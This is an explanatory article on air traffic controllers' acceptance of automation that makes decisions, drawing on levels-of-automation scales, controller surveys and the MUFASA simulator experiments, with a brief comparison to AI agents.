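# Will people accept AI tools that take decisions out of their hands? The evidence from air traffic control

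## Air traffic control and the levels at which a machine can decide

Air traffic controllers direct aircraft from the ground to prevent collisions and keep traffic moving. Computers have helped them for decades by showing where each aircraft is and warning when two are about to come too close. Controllers like this help, but they are much less keen on a computer that chooses what the aircraft should do. De Rooij notes this in *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (2025), a doctoral thesis from Delft that draws on surveys of controllers around the world.

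Other occupations now face the same choice. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. It can propose a change to a company's software and wait for approval, or it can make the change itself. Whether the controllers' reaction helps predict what programmers, doctors, their employers and the AI companies will do depends on exactly what a controller decides and what it means for a machine to decide it instead.

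### What a controller does

The main purpose of the US air traffic control system is to prevent collisions, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) order to controllers. Controllers do this by keeping a minimum distance, called separation, between aircraft. Under radar, the minimum is 3 to 5 miles horizontally, depending on the type of facility and the quality of the radar data, or 1,000 feet vertically, according to the aviation magazine Flying. One aircraft may pass directly over another if the height between them is enough.

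Controllers look after blocks of airspace called sectors. At Maastricht, a centre that handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-western Germany, two people staff each sector. The executive controller talks to the pilots and has the final say, while the coordinating controller arranges with neighbouring sectors how flights will enter and leave. While a flight is in the sector, the executive controller issues clearances, which are instructions or permissions to fly a given heading, route or height. Speed instructions are rarer in the cruise, because an airliner at high altitude has only a narrow range of possible speeds. When the flight reaches the edge of the sector, the controller hands it over to the next one and tells the pilots to change to that sector's radio frequency.

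A controller's core task is to notice when two aircraft will come too close and choose a change that prevents it, which is called conflict detection and resolution. Computers already do much of the detection. De Rooij describes a short-term alert, which covers about the next two minutes and extends each aircraft's present course and speed, and a medium-term alert, which covers up to 20 minutes and uses the flight plan. Maastricht also has a menu that marks a clearance as unsafe before the controller sends it. When de Rooij wrote, controllers still chose the solution themselves. Researchers have published many algorithms that solve conflicts, but nobody has been able to prove that they are always safe, so they could not get the certification required for use.

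Air traffic flow management is a separate activity from air traffic control. CANSO's *Air Traffic Flow Management (ATFM) Toolkit*, a guide from the trade body for air traffic control providers, explains that flow managers match expected traffic to the number of flights controllers can handle. LibreTexts' *Air Traffic Flow Management (ATFM)*, an online textbook chapter, puts the first phase of this work as much as a year before the flights and the second between roughly two days and three hours before. A flow manager might close a route to keep a region from becoming congested on a holiday weekend. That decision affects hundreds of passengers and can cost airlines money, but there is time to revise it, and controllers can still prevent a collision if the plan is bad. A controller with a conflict has minutes, sometimes less. Trusting a tool to decide for a flow manager is therefore different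 from trusting one to decide for a controller, even if the two run on similar software.

### Ten levels, from no help to no human

The usual scale for describing how much a machine decides comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. It has ten levels. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), an expert panel's study of automating the controller's job, includes a version for controllers.

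In an invented example, two airliners are cruising at the same height at 480 knots, or eight miles a minute. One is flying east and the other north, and their paths cross. The northbound flight will reach the crossing point in seven and a half minutes and the eastbound flight half a minute later. Half a minute is four miles at that speed, and because the paths are at right angles, the closest the two will come is four divided by the square root of two, or a little under three miles. The controller has to keep them at least five miles apart. One good solution is to turn the eastbound flight ten degrees to the right, so that it passes behind the other and comes no closer than about ten miles.

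| Level | What the computer does | The two airliners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help with the choice | The controller works out a solution alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The tool lists every turn, climb and descent that would work |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The tool lists three |
| 4 | Suggests one | The tool suggests the right turn; the controller can issue it or something else |
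| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | The controller presses a key and the tool sends the turn to the cockpit |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the human vetoes it in time | A countdown starts; at zero the tool sends the turn |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the human | The tool sends the turn and reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the human if asked | The controller has to ask why the flight turned |
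| 9 | Acts, and tells the human if it selects to do so | The controller may or may not hear about the turn |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | The tool runs the sector |

Decision authority, the power to choose the action, passes from the controller to the machine between levels 5 and 6. Suppose two aircraft are converging, the machine proposes a turn, and the controller is busy with another flight and does nothing. At level 5 the machine needs the controller's approval, so the aircraft keep converging, whereas at level 6 it sends the turn unless the controller objects. Researchers call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception, terms that de Rooij takes from the aviation researcher Charles Billings. Under management by exception, a controller who doesn't object because they are tired, distracted or too trusting has in effect agreed.

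Authority passes from the controller to the machine more gradually than it appears in the table. At level 6 the controller can still veto a decision until the countdown ends, and loses that power only at level 7. Even at level 3, the tool has already discarded most of the possible solutions before the controller sees any. The National Research Council panel measured the automation of decisions by how far the system restricts the controller's choices. A controller who approves every suggestion in two seconds under heavy traffic keeps formal authority but may not be using much of it.

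A machine's autonomy is also different from its authority. *Flight to the Future* (1997), the first of the National Research Council panel's two studies, takes this distinction from the researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods. An autonomous machine carries on by itself once somebody has switched it on, while a machine with authority, in their stricter sense, does things the operator cannot override. The Airbus A320 has protections with this kind of authority. They watch the aircraft without prompting and stop pilots from taking it outside safe limits, and a pilot can defeat them only by turning off certain flight control computers. The Boeing 777's protections also watch the aircraft without prompting, but they have "soft" limits that the crew can push through.

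### Four stages, each with its own level

The table has no separate level for tools that only warn of a problem, though this kind of help is common. If the tool colours the two airliners red eight minutes before they would meet and does nothing more, that may be the most useful thing any tool does that day, but it counts as level 1 on the scale above because the computer has offered no solution.

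*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage a little or a lot. With the two airliners, radar gathers their positions, the alert system analyses them, a person or a machine chooses the correct turn, and a radio call or digital message gives the pilot the instruction.

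Air traffic control has not automated these stages in order. Machines do most of the gathering and a large share of the analysing. They also do some of the carrying out, since controllers can send clearances to the cockpit as text by data link instead of by radio. Automation lags at the third stage, deciding. De Rooij finds the same gap in Europe's official plan for modernising air traffic control, which has its own scale from 0 to 5. European centres were at level 0 in 2025 and moving towards level 1, at which the computer offers options. The planners expect level 2, where the computer proposes the best solution and the controller approves or changes it, by 2035. Management by exception begins at level 3. By 2045 the planners hope for level 4, where the machine takes every decision silently within set limits and calls for a human when it reaches them. The 2025 edition drops level 5, which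 would have no human at all.

### What the 1998 panel advised

The National Research Council panel had said in 1998 how far automation should go at each stage, using three scales where Parasuraman and colleagues later had four stages. For information, the panel strongly favored reliable, high-level automation that filters and combines data, checks them for errors and shows how certain they are.

The panel's answer on automating decisions depended on risk. It was happy for machines to do a lot of the work that has predictable results, such as handing a flight to the next sector. A clearance is riskier, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it wrongly. For tasks like that, the panel said, automation should go no further than suggesting one preferred option, which is level 4. Any design that went further would have to prevent lapses in attention, loss of the controller's mental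 picture of the traffic, decay of skills, damage to teamwork and complacency. It would also have to let people recover when the machine failed.

The panel then recommended that when the computer suggests a single option, the controller should carry it out by hand or by voice, because a person who has to speak an instruction is more likely to review it first. The highest level of automation the panel accepted for risky decisions was therefore level 4, one below management by consent. But in the panel's own account, a controller at level 4 might relay a suggested clearance over data link with a single keystroke, and it is hard to say how that differs from approving it at level 5.

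The panel based this more on expert judgement than on measurement. It warned in its 1997 volume that most of what researchers knew about people and automation came from aircraft cockpits and, to a lesser extent, from factories and process plants. Its reasons were also mainly about safety, whereas a controller might dislike a level 6 tool for other reasons, such as pride in the work, fear for the job or worry about who takes the blame. The panel touched on such reasons when it discussed "free flight", a proposal to let pilots choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. It suggested that, for controllers, losing authority to pilots may raise the same problems as losing it to a computer. If that is right, some of the resistance to machines that decide is resistance to losing authority at all.

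### Are the levels any use?

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning argue for abandoning the scales because, after 65 years, designers still cannot use them to predict how moving a system up a level will affect performance, workload and awareness in complex work. The best-known support for such predictions is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, but only four of the 18 used anyone other than students. In the one with en-route controllers, the degree of automation did not correlate with any of the six outcomes, which covered workload, awareness, and performance both in normal running and after a return to manual work. Jamieson and Skraaning added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators, whose awareness of the situation rose with automation.

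The zeros deserve some caution because the method treats any difference short of statistical significance as a tie, and small experiments can easily produce ties. The practical evidence is harder to dismiss. Several airlines wrote policies telling pilots which level of automation to use, then dropped the levels because the autopilot, automatic throttle and route computer can each be on or off in any combination. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the room had found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

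This is a strong argument against predicting performance from a level number, but a much weaker one against using the scale to describe who decides. The 1998 panel itself had said that its levels were qualitative and not a true ranking. The airlines' trouble does suggest asking separately, for each function of a tool, what happens if the human does nothing and whether the human can still stop it.

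### Whose acceptance, and how anyone would know

Acceptance means willingness to use a tool. Researchers can measure it by what people say in a survey (stated acceptance) or by what they do when they have the tool (observed acceptance). The two can differ in either direction. A controller who reads a one-sentence description of a computer that "decides" may picture something clumsier than the real product and refuse it. Another may approve of a tool on a questionnaire and then ignore its advice all shift.

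In De Rooij's simulator study, controllers from Maastricht could delegate flights to an automated system, and the computer suggested which ones. They mostly ignored the suggestions and chose flights themselves, but they may still have been quite content to hand some over. In service, an employer can require people to use a tool, so high use can reflect obedience as much as willingness.

Controllers are front-line operators, the people whose work the tool would take over, as doctors and programmers are with AI. The deploying organisation, here the agency that runs the centre, chooses the tool and has its own reasons for wanting it. De Rooij lists staff shortages and growing traffic among the pressures for automation, and the National Research Council panel pointed to airlines with thin margins that lose heavily from short delays. An agency may want a level 6 tool that its controllers would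 refuse. It may also turn down a tool they would happily use, because its lawyers or its regulator object.

AI developers, the companies that build and release AI models, are the third party. They set how much an agent can do without approval in the products they sell. They are also deploying organisations, since their own programmers and researchers use the company's agents every day, so they have to decide this for their staff as well as their customers.

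## Surveys in which controllers' support falls when the machine decides

Marek Bekier, Brett Molesworth and Ann Williamson, researchers at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, wanted to know how much automation controllers would accept. They used the term "tipping point" for the level beyond which people are no longer willing to accept a tool. Bekier and one or both of the others ran an online survey of controllers, interviews with 20 controllers, a study of people outside the profession, and an experiment in which 40 people tried a tool.

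### Two imaginary tools

The team made up two decision-making tools, put each into a scenario, and asked controllers how willing they would be to use them. Earlier research suggested that people are more inclined to accept a machine if they trust it to keep doing its job, and that job satisfaction matters too. It was therefore reasonable to guess that the controllers who refused would be those who distrusted machines or were unhappy in their jobs, or perhaps the older ones.

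These traits were poor predictors. Bekier's 2013 doctoral thesis, *Automation acceptance in air traffic management*, reports that factors such as trust and job satisfaction explained only 4 to 7% of the variance in controllers' willingness. If controllers rated their willingness from 1 to 7, and guessing the average for every controller were typically off by about 1.5 points, the best prediction from their age, trust and job satisfaction would still be off by about 1.45. Which of these traits mattered also depended on what the tool was for.

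The level of automation had a clearer effect. Bekier found that controllers' acceptance dropped at the point where the decision passed from them to the machine. On the ten-level scale, this most closely matches the step from level 5, where the machine needs approval to act, to level 6, where it acts unless someone stops it.

How far acceptance fell is much less clear. Bekier's summary of the thesis says where the drop occurred, but not how large it was, how many controllers answered or how the questions were worded. Svensson and Peukert (2022) come closest to giving a figure. Reviewing earlier work in *User Experiences and Expectations Towards Automation and Safety in Air Traffic Control*, they write that few of the team's respondents approved of a tool that moved the decision away from the operator, while controllers could agree to tools that help organise the material for a decision. "Few"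 could mean 5% or 25%. Either way, most controllers in the survey didn't approve of the tool, but without a figure for the level of automation below it, we can't tell how sharply support fell.

The 4 to 7% measures how much trust explains the differences between controllers, so it doesn't show that trust has little to do with the drop. If nearly every controller distrusts a machine that picks the headings, distrust could cause the whole drop and still explain almost none of the differences. In the same way, tiredness may be why a night shift makes mistakes even if it can't explain who makes the most, since they're all tired. The survey is decent evidence that age and general attitudes don't distinguish the controllers who accept the machine from those who refuse it, but weaker evidence about why some refuse.

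In *Cleared for Takeoff*, Schon, Bruder and colleagues (2025) surveyed 83 controllers and reported a very different figure. Their statistical model explains 78.5% of the variance in intention to use AI. Emotion and trust in the technology both had significant effects. Transparency, meaning how well controllers felt they could see what the system was doing, affected intention through trust.

The difference is more likely to come from what the researchers measured than from controllers becoming that much more predictable in a decade or so. Schon and colleagues built on the Technology Acceptance Model, a standard theory in which people intend to use a tool when they think it is useful and easy to use. Surveys based on such models ask people what they think and feel about the technology, then whether they intend to use it. A controller who has just reported trusting AI and feeling good about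 it has largely answered the last question already. Age and job satisfaction don't depend on any tool, so it is much harder to predict controllers' answers from them. A model fitted to 83 people will also tend to do worse on another 83. And someone can intend to use AI without being willing to let it decide, so the 78.5% has little bearing on where the tipping point lies.

### What twenty controllers enjoy

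Because the usual predictors had done so badly, the Sydney team looked for others. For *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology*, Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson (2011) interviewed 20 volunteers from one central European air navigation provider. The controllers had 15 years' experience on average, and each spent about half an hour answering six open questions.

The interviewer first asked the controllers which parts of their daily work they found most motivating. Of the 39 things they named, nine were radar work, nine were the challenge, six were conflict detection and resolution, four were talking to pilots, and only one was safety. But when the interviewer asked for the most important task, 17 of the 26 answers were safety or separation. Controllers evidently know that safety is the purpose of the job, but they find solving problems more motivating.

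Controllers' most common dislike about the job was "no traffic", with nine of 24 mentions. In six answers, controllers named nothing negative about the job. Most of the rest were about regulations, repetitive work and distracting side tasks.

Bekier and colleagues conclude that controllers want machines to take the boring and standardised tasks and leave conflict resolution to them. They suggest that a provider would find it easier to automate flight data, routine coordination and hand-offs to the next sector. Their conclusion fits the answers but is partly an inference, because none of the six questions was about which tasks a machine should take over. The closest one was about the design features controllers would insist on in a new automated system, and 27 of the 51 answers were about ease of use.

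The most common complaint, "no traffic", also fits the conclusion less well than it first seems. It describes a shift with nothing to solve rather than a task a machine could take over, and a tool that solved the conflicts itself would make such shifts more common. A controller who dislikes boredom could therefore want help with dull tasks and still refuse a level 6 tool.

The interviews also covered the tools controllers already had. Of 31 complaints, 14 were about user-friendliness, 11 about functionality (whether the tool served its purpose), and six about quality, including false alarms and poor accuracy. The team took these three themes as its new candidate explanations for acceptance.

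The last question was whether automation could already perform the core tasks better than humans. All 20 controllers said no. Bekier and colleagues admit that the question was leading, and there are other reasons not to rely on the result. The question was about the technology of the time, and the controllers were right in 2011 that no machine was doing their core job, let alone doing it better. It also asked about superiority rather than acceptance, and people can be happy to own a dishwasher that they think washes worse than they do. Finally, the sample was small and not random. Even in a random sample, 20 unanimous answers would be compatible with about one controller in seven thinking otherwise.

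### People with no licence to lose

In the third study, Bekier tested the three new factors and a range of levels of automation with people who were not controllers. The factors did very little to predict who would accept a tool, but the tipping point came at the same level of automation as it had with the controllers.

This is probably the most useful result for anyone who wants to apply the controllers' reaction to other occupations. The people in this sample had no controller's licence to lose, no career in the tower and no years of pride in solving conflicts, yet they were no more willing than controllers to go further up the scale. At least some of the reluctance therefore probably comes from something more general.

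The result could mislead in two ways. First, outsiders are passengers. A person who has never worked a radar screen may want a human in charge of the aircraft they fly in, but that preference wouldn't show what they'd accept in their own job. Second, on a scale running from manual to automatic, the point where the human stops choosing stands out. Two groups could both draw the line there for that reason, while differing a lot in how many people refuse to go beyond it and how strongly they feel.

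Bekier and Molesworth later let people use a tool before asking about it. They trained 40 people on a computer-based air traffic control programme, then gave each two exercises, one with automation and one without. They varied the order so that practice or fatigue wouldn't favour either exercise. After people had worked with the automation, their tipping point was lower, which means they would accept less of it than before.

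The tipping point did not go up in this experiment, although it should have if mere contact with automation made people comfortable. This is evidence against the simple idea that resistance is just unfamiliarity and will wear off, which people who introduce new tools often hope is true.

This was a single experiment with a short exposure, and the result has many possible explanations. The participants may have found the tool clumsy, or enjoyed doing the task themselves and not wanted to lose it. They may also have seen for the first time what it's like to watch a machine work. A year with an excellent tool could have the opposite effect. But the experiment does show that the tipping point can move quickly, which seems slightly at odds with the earlier finding that it was the same in two very different groups. Perhaps people who have never used a tool share a default reaction to the idea of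 one, and that reaction then changes depending on how their experience with it goes.

### Swedish and Australian controllers

Others have found the same ordering with different questions. The most detailed evidence is a questionnaire that 113 Swedish controllers answered. They had been in the job for an average of 21 years, and 91 of them were 40 or older.

In *Expected teamwork attributes between human operator and automation in air traffic control*, Svensson and Rönnberg (2022) analysed the part of a survey about working with future automation. Controllers rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They agreed far more that automation should "only provide suggestions for me to choose from" than that it should "make decisions without my involvement", a gap that would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. They agreed just as little that automation should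 be able to take control from them if necessary. They rated being able to take control back from the automation above being able to delegate control to it. Ratings didn't differ significantly between less and more experienced controllers.

None of the survey's statements describes management by consent (level 5) or management by exception (level 6), the two levels on either side of the tipping point. The statements cover machines that only suggest, which are at levels 2 to 4, and machines that decide "without my involvement", which are at level 7 or above. In the free-text answers, respondents seemed comfortable with automation that performs an action once the controller has accepted it, and one described exactly that arrangement when asked how they would like to work. Level 5 therefore looks acceptable to many Swedish controllers, but no question covered the countdown at level 6.

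The comments also varied more than the averages suggest. One controller refused to become a monitor over the system, and another wrote "Just let me monitor". One thought that less human involvement would leave less room for human error. Another liked the craftsmanship of the job. Many wrote that they didn't know what they wanted, which is reasonable because the tool they were asked about doesn't exist.

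Svensson and Peukert used another part of the same questionnaire, in which the 113 controllers compared today's systems with those they expected in the future. They expected more automation, more workload, less safety and less situation awareness, which is a controller's grasp of where the traffic is and what it will do next. Dividing each test statistic by the square root of the sample size gives the average change relative to how much controllers differed in the change they expected. The expected fall in safety is about 1.1 standard deviations, the rise in workload a little under half of one, and the fall in situation awareness about 1.5. The published statistic for situation awareness has the sign of an increase, but this is presumably a misprint, because the text and chart both describe a fall.

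This matters for the tipping point because a controller who expects automation to make flying less safe has a good reason to refuse it, apart from any concern about authority. In nine workshops with 35 controllers, Svensson and Peukert heard reasons for this expectation. Participants said that conflict alerts are sometimes wrong so often that people stop reacting to the real ones, and that double-checking the system's information adds to their work. They didn't want to be the backup system, and they worried about having to take over suddenly if the automation failed with more traffic than they were used to.

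In an earlier survey from the same research group, *Automation, teamwork, and the feared loss of safety*, Svensson, Lundberg and colleagues (2021) report that controllers believed safety would increase with automation, as long as the automation worked as expected. Svensson and Peukert, however, describe the same study as finding that controllers believed safety would fall. Both descriptions could be fair if controllers think working automation would help but doubt that they will get it. In that case, their answers would depend heavily on whether the question lets them assume that the tool works.

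*In automation we trust* (Langford, Kille and colleagues, 2022) is an online survey of current and former controllers in Australia. Tools that supported the controller were more likely to win acceptance than tools that took over the controller's decisions and authority. The three biggest safety risks respondents saw in moving to more automated systems were poor understanding or training, the loss of skills, and the changing role of the controller. The effect of automation on situation awareness also varied among respondents. Electronic strips, the digital version of the paper slips on which controllers keep track of each flight, seemed to help in some roles and hurt in others.

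Svensson and Peukert cite a 2001 study of controllers' and managers' attitudes by Brian Hilburn and M. Flynn as an example of the resistance and scepticism that automation can meet. They also cite Hilburn's 2000 tests of an aid for resolving conflicts, where the lesson was that controllers may accept advice as long as they make the decision themselves.

### A wider survey with a gentler slope

The broadest recent survey comes from the EU's aviation regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports answers, collected up to January 2024, from 231 professionals across the aviation industry who all had some connection with AI. They rated each of eight imaginary cases from 1 to 7 for comfort, trust and acceptance.

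In the worst-rated case, AI replaced the person's role in air traffic control, so they stood to lose their skills. The second-best case, in which the AI worked in a team with a human, averaged 4.71 over the three ratings. The best, at 4.88, was an AI that allocates airlines to airport terminals, a task with no direct bearing on safety. This is the order one would expect from Bekier's work.

The decline is modest, though. Comfort with the replacement case averaged 3.62, about one point below the average for all eight cases and not far below the middle of the scale. In that case controllers would lose the decision, the skill and perhaps the job, so the low score can't be attributed to any one of these losses.

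Berlenga's respondents also considered an AI that could take over and automatically start a go-around, in which a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away to try again. The AI would be making a decision in flight with lives at stake, yet its acceptance score was 4.27, almost the same as the average of 4.34 for all the cases. Perhaps people in aviation are used to aircraft that intervene at the limits of safe flight, as the Airbus protections do, or perhaps they mind less when a machine takes a rare emergency decision than when it takes the decisions that make up their working day. Either way, the score is hard to reconcile with the idea that any transfer of decision authority will put people off.

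Berlenga also reports that 171 of the 231 respondents (74%) found at least one case unacceptable. Each respondent rated eight cases, and a score of 3 or less for acceptance on any one of them was enough to be included in the 171, so the average refusal rate per case could be far below 74%. If refusals fell at random, a rate of about 16% per case would produce the same total. The true rate is probably higher, because somebody who refuses one case is likely to refuse others.

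### What an answer about an imaginary tool can show

A survey can describe what a hypothetical tool does and who approves its actions, but unless it also states how often the tool is wrong, each respondent has to guess. Those guesses could make support fall sharply once the tool makes the decisions, even among people who don't care who has authority.

Suppose a tool saves a controller 20 seconds on each conflict, but checking its solution takes 10. Under management by consent, the controller still saves 10 seconds. Letting the tool act alone saves another 10. Now suppose one solution in a thousand is bad and the check would have caught it. Over a thousand conflicts, dropping the check saves 10,000 seconds, or a little under three hours, and lets one bad clearance reach a cockpit. Hardly any controller would accept that. If only one solution in ten million were bad, dropping the check would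 save about fifteen working years for each bad clearance, and controllers might reasonably disagree about whether to drop it.

So a controller who imagines a tool with the faults of today's alerts will accept its advice but refuse its decisions, and a survey will record this as a tipping point. Controllers have reason to imagine such a tool. In *Strategic Conformance*, a doctoral thesis on why controllers reject automated advice, Westin (2017) notes that researchers have often blamed past rejections on inaccurate conflict detection, unreliable solutions and false warnings. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) complains in *The future of Air Traffic Management* that new working tools have seldom lived up to their promises in recent decades. If controllers have such tools in mind when they answer surveys, reliable tools should move the tipping point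 once controllers have had time to see that they are reliable.

The rival explanation is that people want to decide, however good the machine is. The psychologist Michèle Rieth interviewed and surveyed controllers about automation and, according to Aviation Today's *How Increasing Levels of Automation Impact Air Traffic Controllers* (2022), found that what matters most to them at work is feeling competent, in control of decisions and connected to other people. A perfectly reliable machine that chose every heading would threaten the first two. Bekier's 20 interviewees liked challenge and disliked quiet shifts, which also points to this explanation.

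These explanations predict different things about better tools, but the surveys do little to distinguish between them. A survey could separate them by giving everyone the same error rate and changing only who decides. The Swedish questionnaire didn't do this, and people could object to its statement about decisions "without my involvement" on both grounds. The outsiders in Bekier's third study make the reliability explanation a little more likely, because they presumably had less of their identity invested in solving conflicts. But they could also have disliked a machine deciding for them, as people might in any job.

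The controllers' managers distributed the Swedish questionnaire, and one of the researchers on both papers works for the national provider. Controllers who know that their employer is considering automation may answer partly to influence what it buys. Their answers would then be closer to a negotiating position than to a forecast of what they would accept, though not dishonest. Volunteers may also have stronger views than colleagues who didn't respond.

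Even so, the order of preference has held up well. Controllers in Sweden and Australia, and the Sydney team's respondents inside and outside the profession, all preferred a machine that helps over one that decides, although the researchers asked in quite different ways. It would be surprising if a new survey of controllers reversed this. The surveys are much weaker evidence of how many people would refuse a particular level 6 tool with a known record, or of whether they would still refuse after six months.

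Some designers already treat such preferences as limits. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, held workshops with expert controllers to establish how much a controller should be able to delegate, when control should pass between controller and machine, and how much the machine should explain. Their delegation rules confine the automation to supportive functions. This is a sensible way to build something that controllers will use, but such a system can't show whether they would have accepted more automation, because it stops short of the level at which the surveys predict that support will fall.

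Controllers' answers can be inconsistent even when they judge a real solution on a screen. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a project on why controllers accept automation, starts from an earlier experiment in which controllers rejected 61 of 256 replays of their own past solutions.

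## How controllers respond to machine decisions in simulators

The replays came from MUFASA, the European project that preceded MUFASA 2. Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst wanted to know whether controllers would reject a good solution just because it came from a computer. They built a "machine" that, half the time, secretly gave controllers their own earlier solutions.

### Advice that controllers had written themselves

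Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland took part, with 2.5 years' experience on average. Westin describes the procedure in his thesis. In the first week the controllers worked by hand through short traffic scenarios on a simplified radar screen, each with one planned conflict between two aircraft. The aircraft couldn't change height, so the controllers had to resolve the conflict with a turn, a change of speed or both. When a controller selected an aircraft, a ring around it showed which headings were safe.

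The researchers spent the next two weeks turning these solutions into scripts. In the final week the same controllers came back to work with what they believed was an automated adviser. As the planned conflict approached, the tool beeped, selected one of the two aircraft and drew a suggested turn or speed change, and the controller clicked "accept" or "reject". Half of the suggestions were the controller's own solution to the same conflict from three weeks earlier. The rest were a colleague's different but safe solution. The researchers had rotated the map and renamed its points, and the controllers said afterwards that they hadn't recognised their own work.

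The experiment varied what Westin calls strategic conformance, which is how closely a tool's solution and apparent reasoning match those of the person it advises. Replaying a controller's own solution gives about the closest match possible.

| Advisories | Accepted | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's own solution | 75.0% | 4.9 seconds |
| Colleague's solution | 56.6% | 5.9 seconds |
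| Heavy traffic | 74.6% | 5.1 seconds |
| Light traffic | 57.0% | 5.7 seconds |

Controllers accepted 337 of 512 advisories, or 65.8%. The thesis describes sixteen assisted runs for each controller, which would make only 256 advisories, so presumably everyone went through the set twice. For the 256 advisories that replayed a controller's own solution, the thesis reports 64 rejections and TU Delft's project page reports 61. The 64 fits the other figures better, because it leaves 192 acceptances, and adding the 145 accepted solutions from colleagues gives 337.

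Controllers clearly preferred their own way of solving a conflict, even when the alternative was also safe. They rejected 43% of their colleagues' solutions, but they also rejected a quarter of their own. If they would have rejected a quarter of their colleagues' solutions whatever the method, more than half of the 43% can be explained without any dislike of the colleague's method.

Fear of mistakes is also a weaker explanation here than it was for the surveys. The researchers told the controllers beforehand that an advisory would always solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way. Controllers who believed this had little safety reason to reject an advisory, and controllers still rejected them a third of the time. But the instructions also encouraged controllers to look for a solution they preferred, which may have increased rejections. Rejecting an advisory was also easy, since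 the controller then had to solve the kind of conflict that controllers solve all day.

The amount of traffic affected acceptance about as much as whose solution it was. Westin suggests that busy controllers didn't fully evaluate the advice before accepting it. If so, controllers accepted more advice in heavy traffic partly because they used less of the authority they still had. The comparison is a bit shaky because there were only two heavy scenarios and two light ones, each with a different conflict, so some of the gap could come from the conflicts.

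### Fifteen seconds to say no

MUFASA also varied what happened if the controller did nothing. Under management by consent, an advisory lapsed if it got no answer within 15 seconds. Under management by exception, the tool carried out an unanswered advisory after 15 seconds. These are levels 5 and 6, on either side of the drop that Bekier found in his survey, so this comparison bears most directly on the tipping point. The researchers detected no difference between the two modes and merged them before running their statistics.

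The two modes differed only when a controller let the clock run out, which seldom happened. Controllers answered in five or six seconds on average, so a person made nearly every decision by looking at the advice and clicking a button, whichever mode the tool was in. Westin acknowledges that the practical difference was subtle. The results are therefore weak evidence that the tipping point disappears once people have a real tool in front of them.

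The result counts against one worry about level 6, that controllers who know silence means yes might reject anything they haven't had time to study, to be safe. That would have produced more rejections under management by exception, and no such increase appeared. But with about 256 advisories in each mode, a gap of up to roughly eight percentage points could have been indistinguishable from chance.

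The experiment also differed from Bekier's survey in that it recorded whether controllers took a particular piece of advice, not whether they would be willing to use a tool that decides. Somebody can click "accept" sixteen times in a row and still not want to work that way for the next twenty years. MUFASA's controllers also had nine or ten seconds to spare on a typical advisory, which gave them ample time to veto it. A proper test of the step from level 5 to level 6 would keep controllers busy enough that some advisories expired and the machine acted alone, and then ask whether they would want the tool at their own centre.

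### Why would anyone reject their own solution?

Controllers may be biased against machines, and reject advice from a computer that they would have accepted from a person. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested this on five experienced Swedish controllers. They told the controllers that the advisories in one session came from an air traffic controller and those in the other from automation, but both sets were scripts based on controllers' earlier solutions.

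The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 advisories. With only one rejection, we can't tell from this test whether bias caused the rejections at Shannon. In the questionnaires, however, controllers rated the solutions labelled "human" as somewhat safer and more like their own, and those labelled "automated" as riskier and harder to work with. Two controllers also reported accepting advisories they disagreed with. This is a reason to be careful with acceptance rates in general, since a volunteer in a simulator with no passengers may follow advice out of politeness or curiosity without being convinced by it.

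Another possibility is that controllers couldn't see why the machine made its suggestions. Nine Swedish trainees tried two versions of the display. The simpler one, used at Shannon, showed which headings were safe at the aircraft's present speed. The richer one showed this for every speed the aircraft could fly, using coloured triangles that also gave a better idea of where the other aircraft was. The trainees found the triangles more cluttered, but said they made the reasoning behind a solution much easier to understand.

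Trainees accepted 26 of the 36 advisories. They accepted slightly more of those that matched their own style, 14 of 18 against 12 of 18, but a gap of two could easily be chance. The acceptance rate was the same with both displays, so people can feel they understand a tool better without taking more of its advice. That matters because explanations are a popular remedy for low acceptance. But Westin and colleagues point out that the triangles only gave a better view of the traffic and didn't explain why the tool had chosen one turn over another. A display that did might have worked better.

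The richer display also made the comparison harder to interpret. Trainees using it solved more conflicts by changing speed, so the display evidently affects how people solve conflicts. The solutions trainees had produced with the simpler display may therefore no longer have been the ones they would choose.

The explanation that fits best is that controllers don't solve the same conflict the same way every time. During the manual runs, all fourteen Swedish participants had met the same conflict four times, disguised among other traffic, with two aircraft on paths at right angles. Whether the controllers were consistent depended on what counted as the same solution. Seven always steered the aircraft they chose behind the other one and four always steered it in front, so eleven were consistent in that respect. But only three always turned the same aircraft to the right.

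Suppose the two airliners are due at the crossing point together. On Monday a controller turns the eastbound flight right, so that it passes behind the northbound one. On Friday the same controller turns the northbound flight left, so that it passes behind the eastbound one. The controller may see both as the same habit of sending one aircraft behind the other. MUFASA would have counted them as different solutions, because it defined a match by which aircraft moved and the type and direction of the instruction. A replayed solution could therefore match exactly what the controller would do on the day it was produced, but differ slightly from what the same controller would do three weeks later. This is an inference, because the follow-up didn't repeat the original experiment with a better definition of a match.

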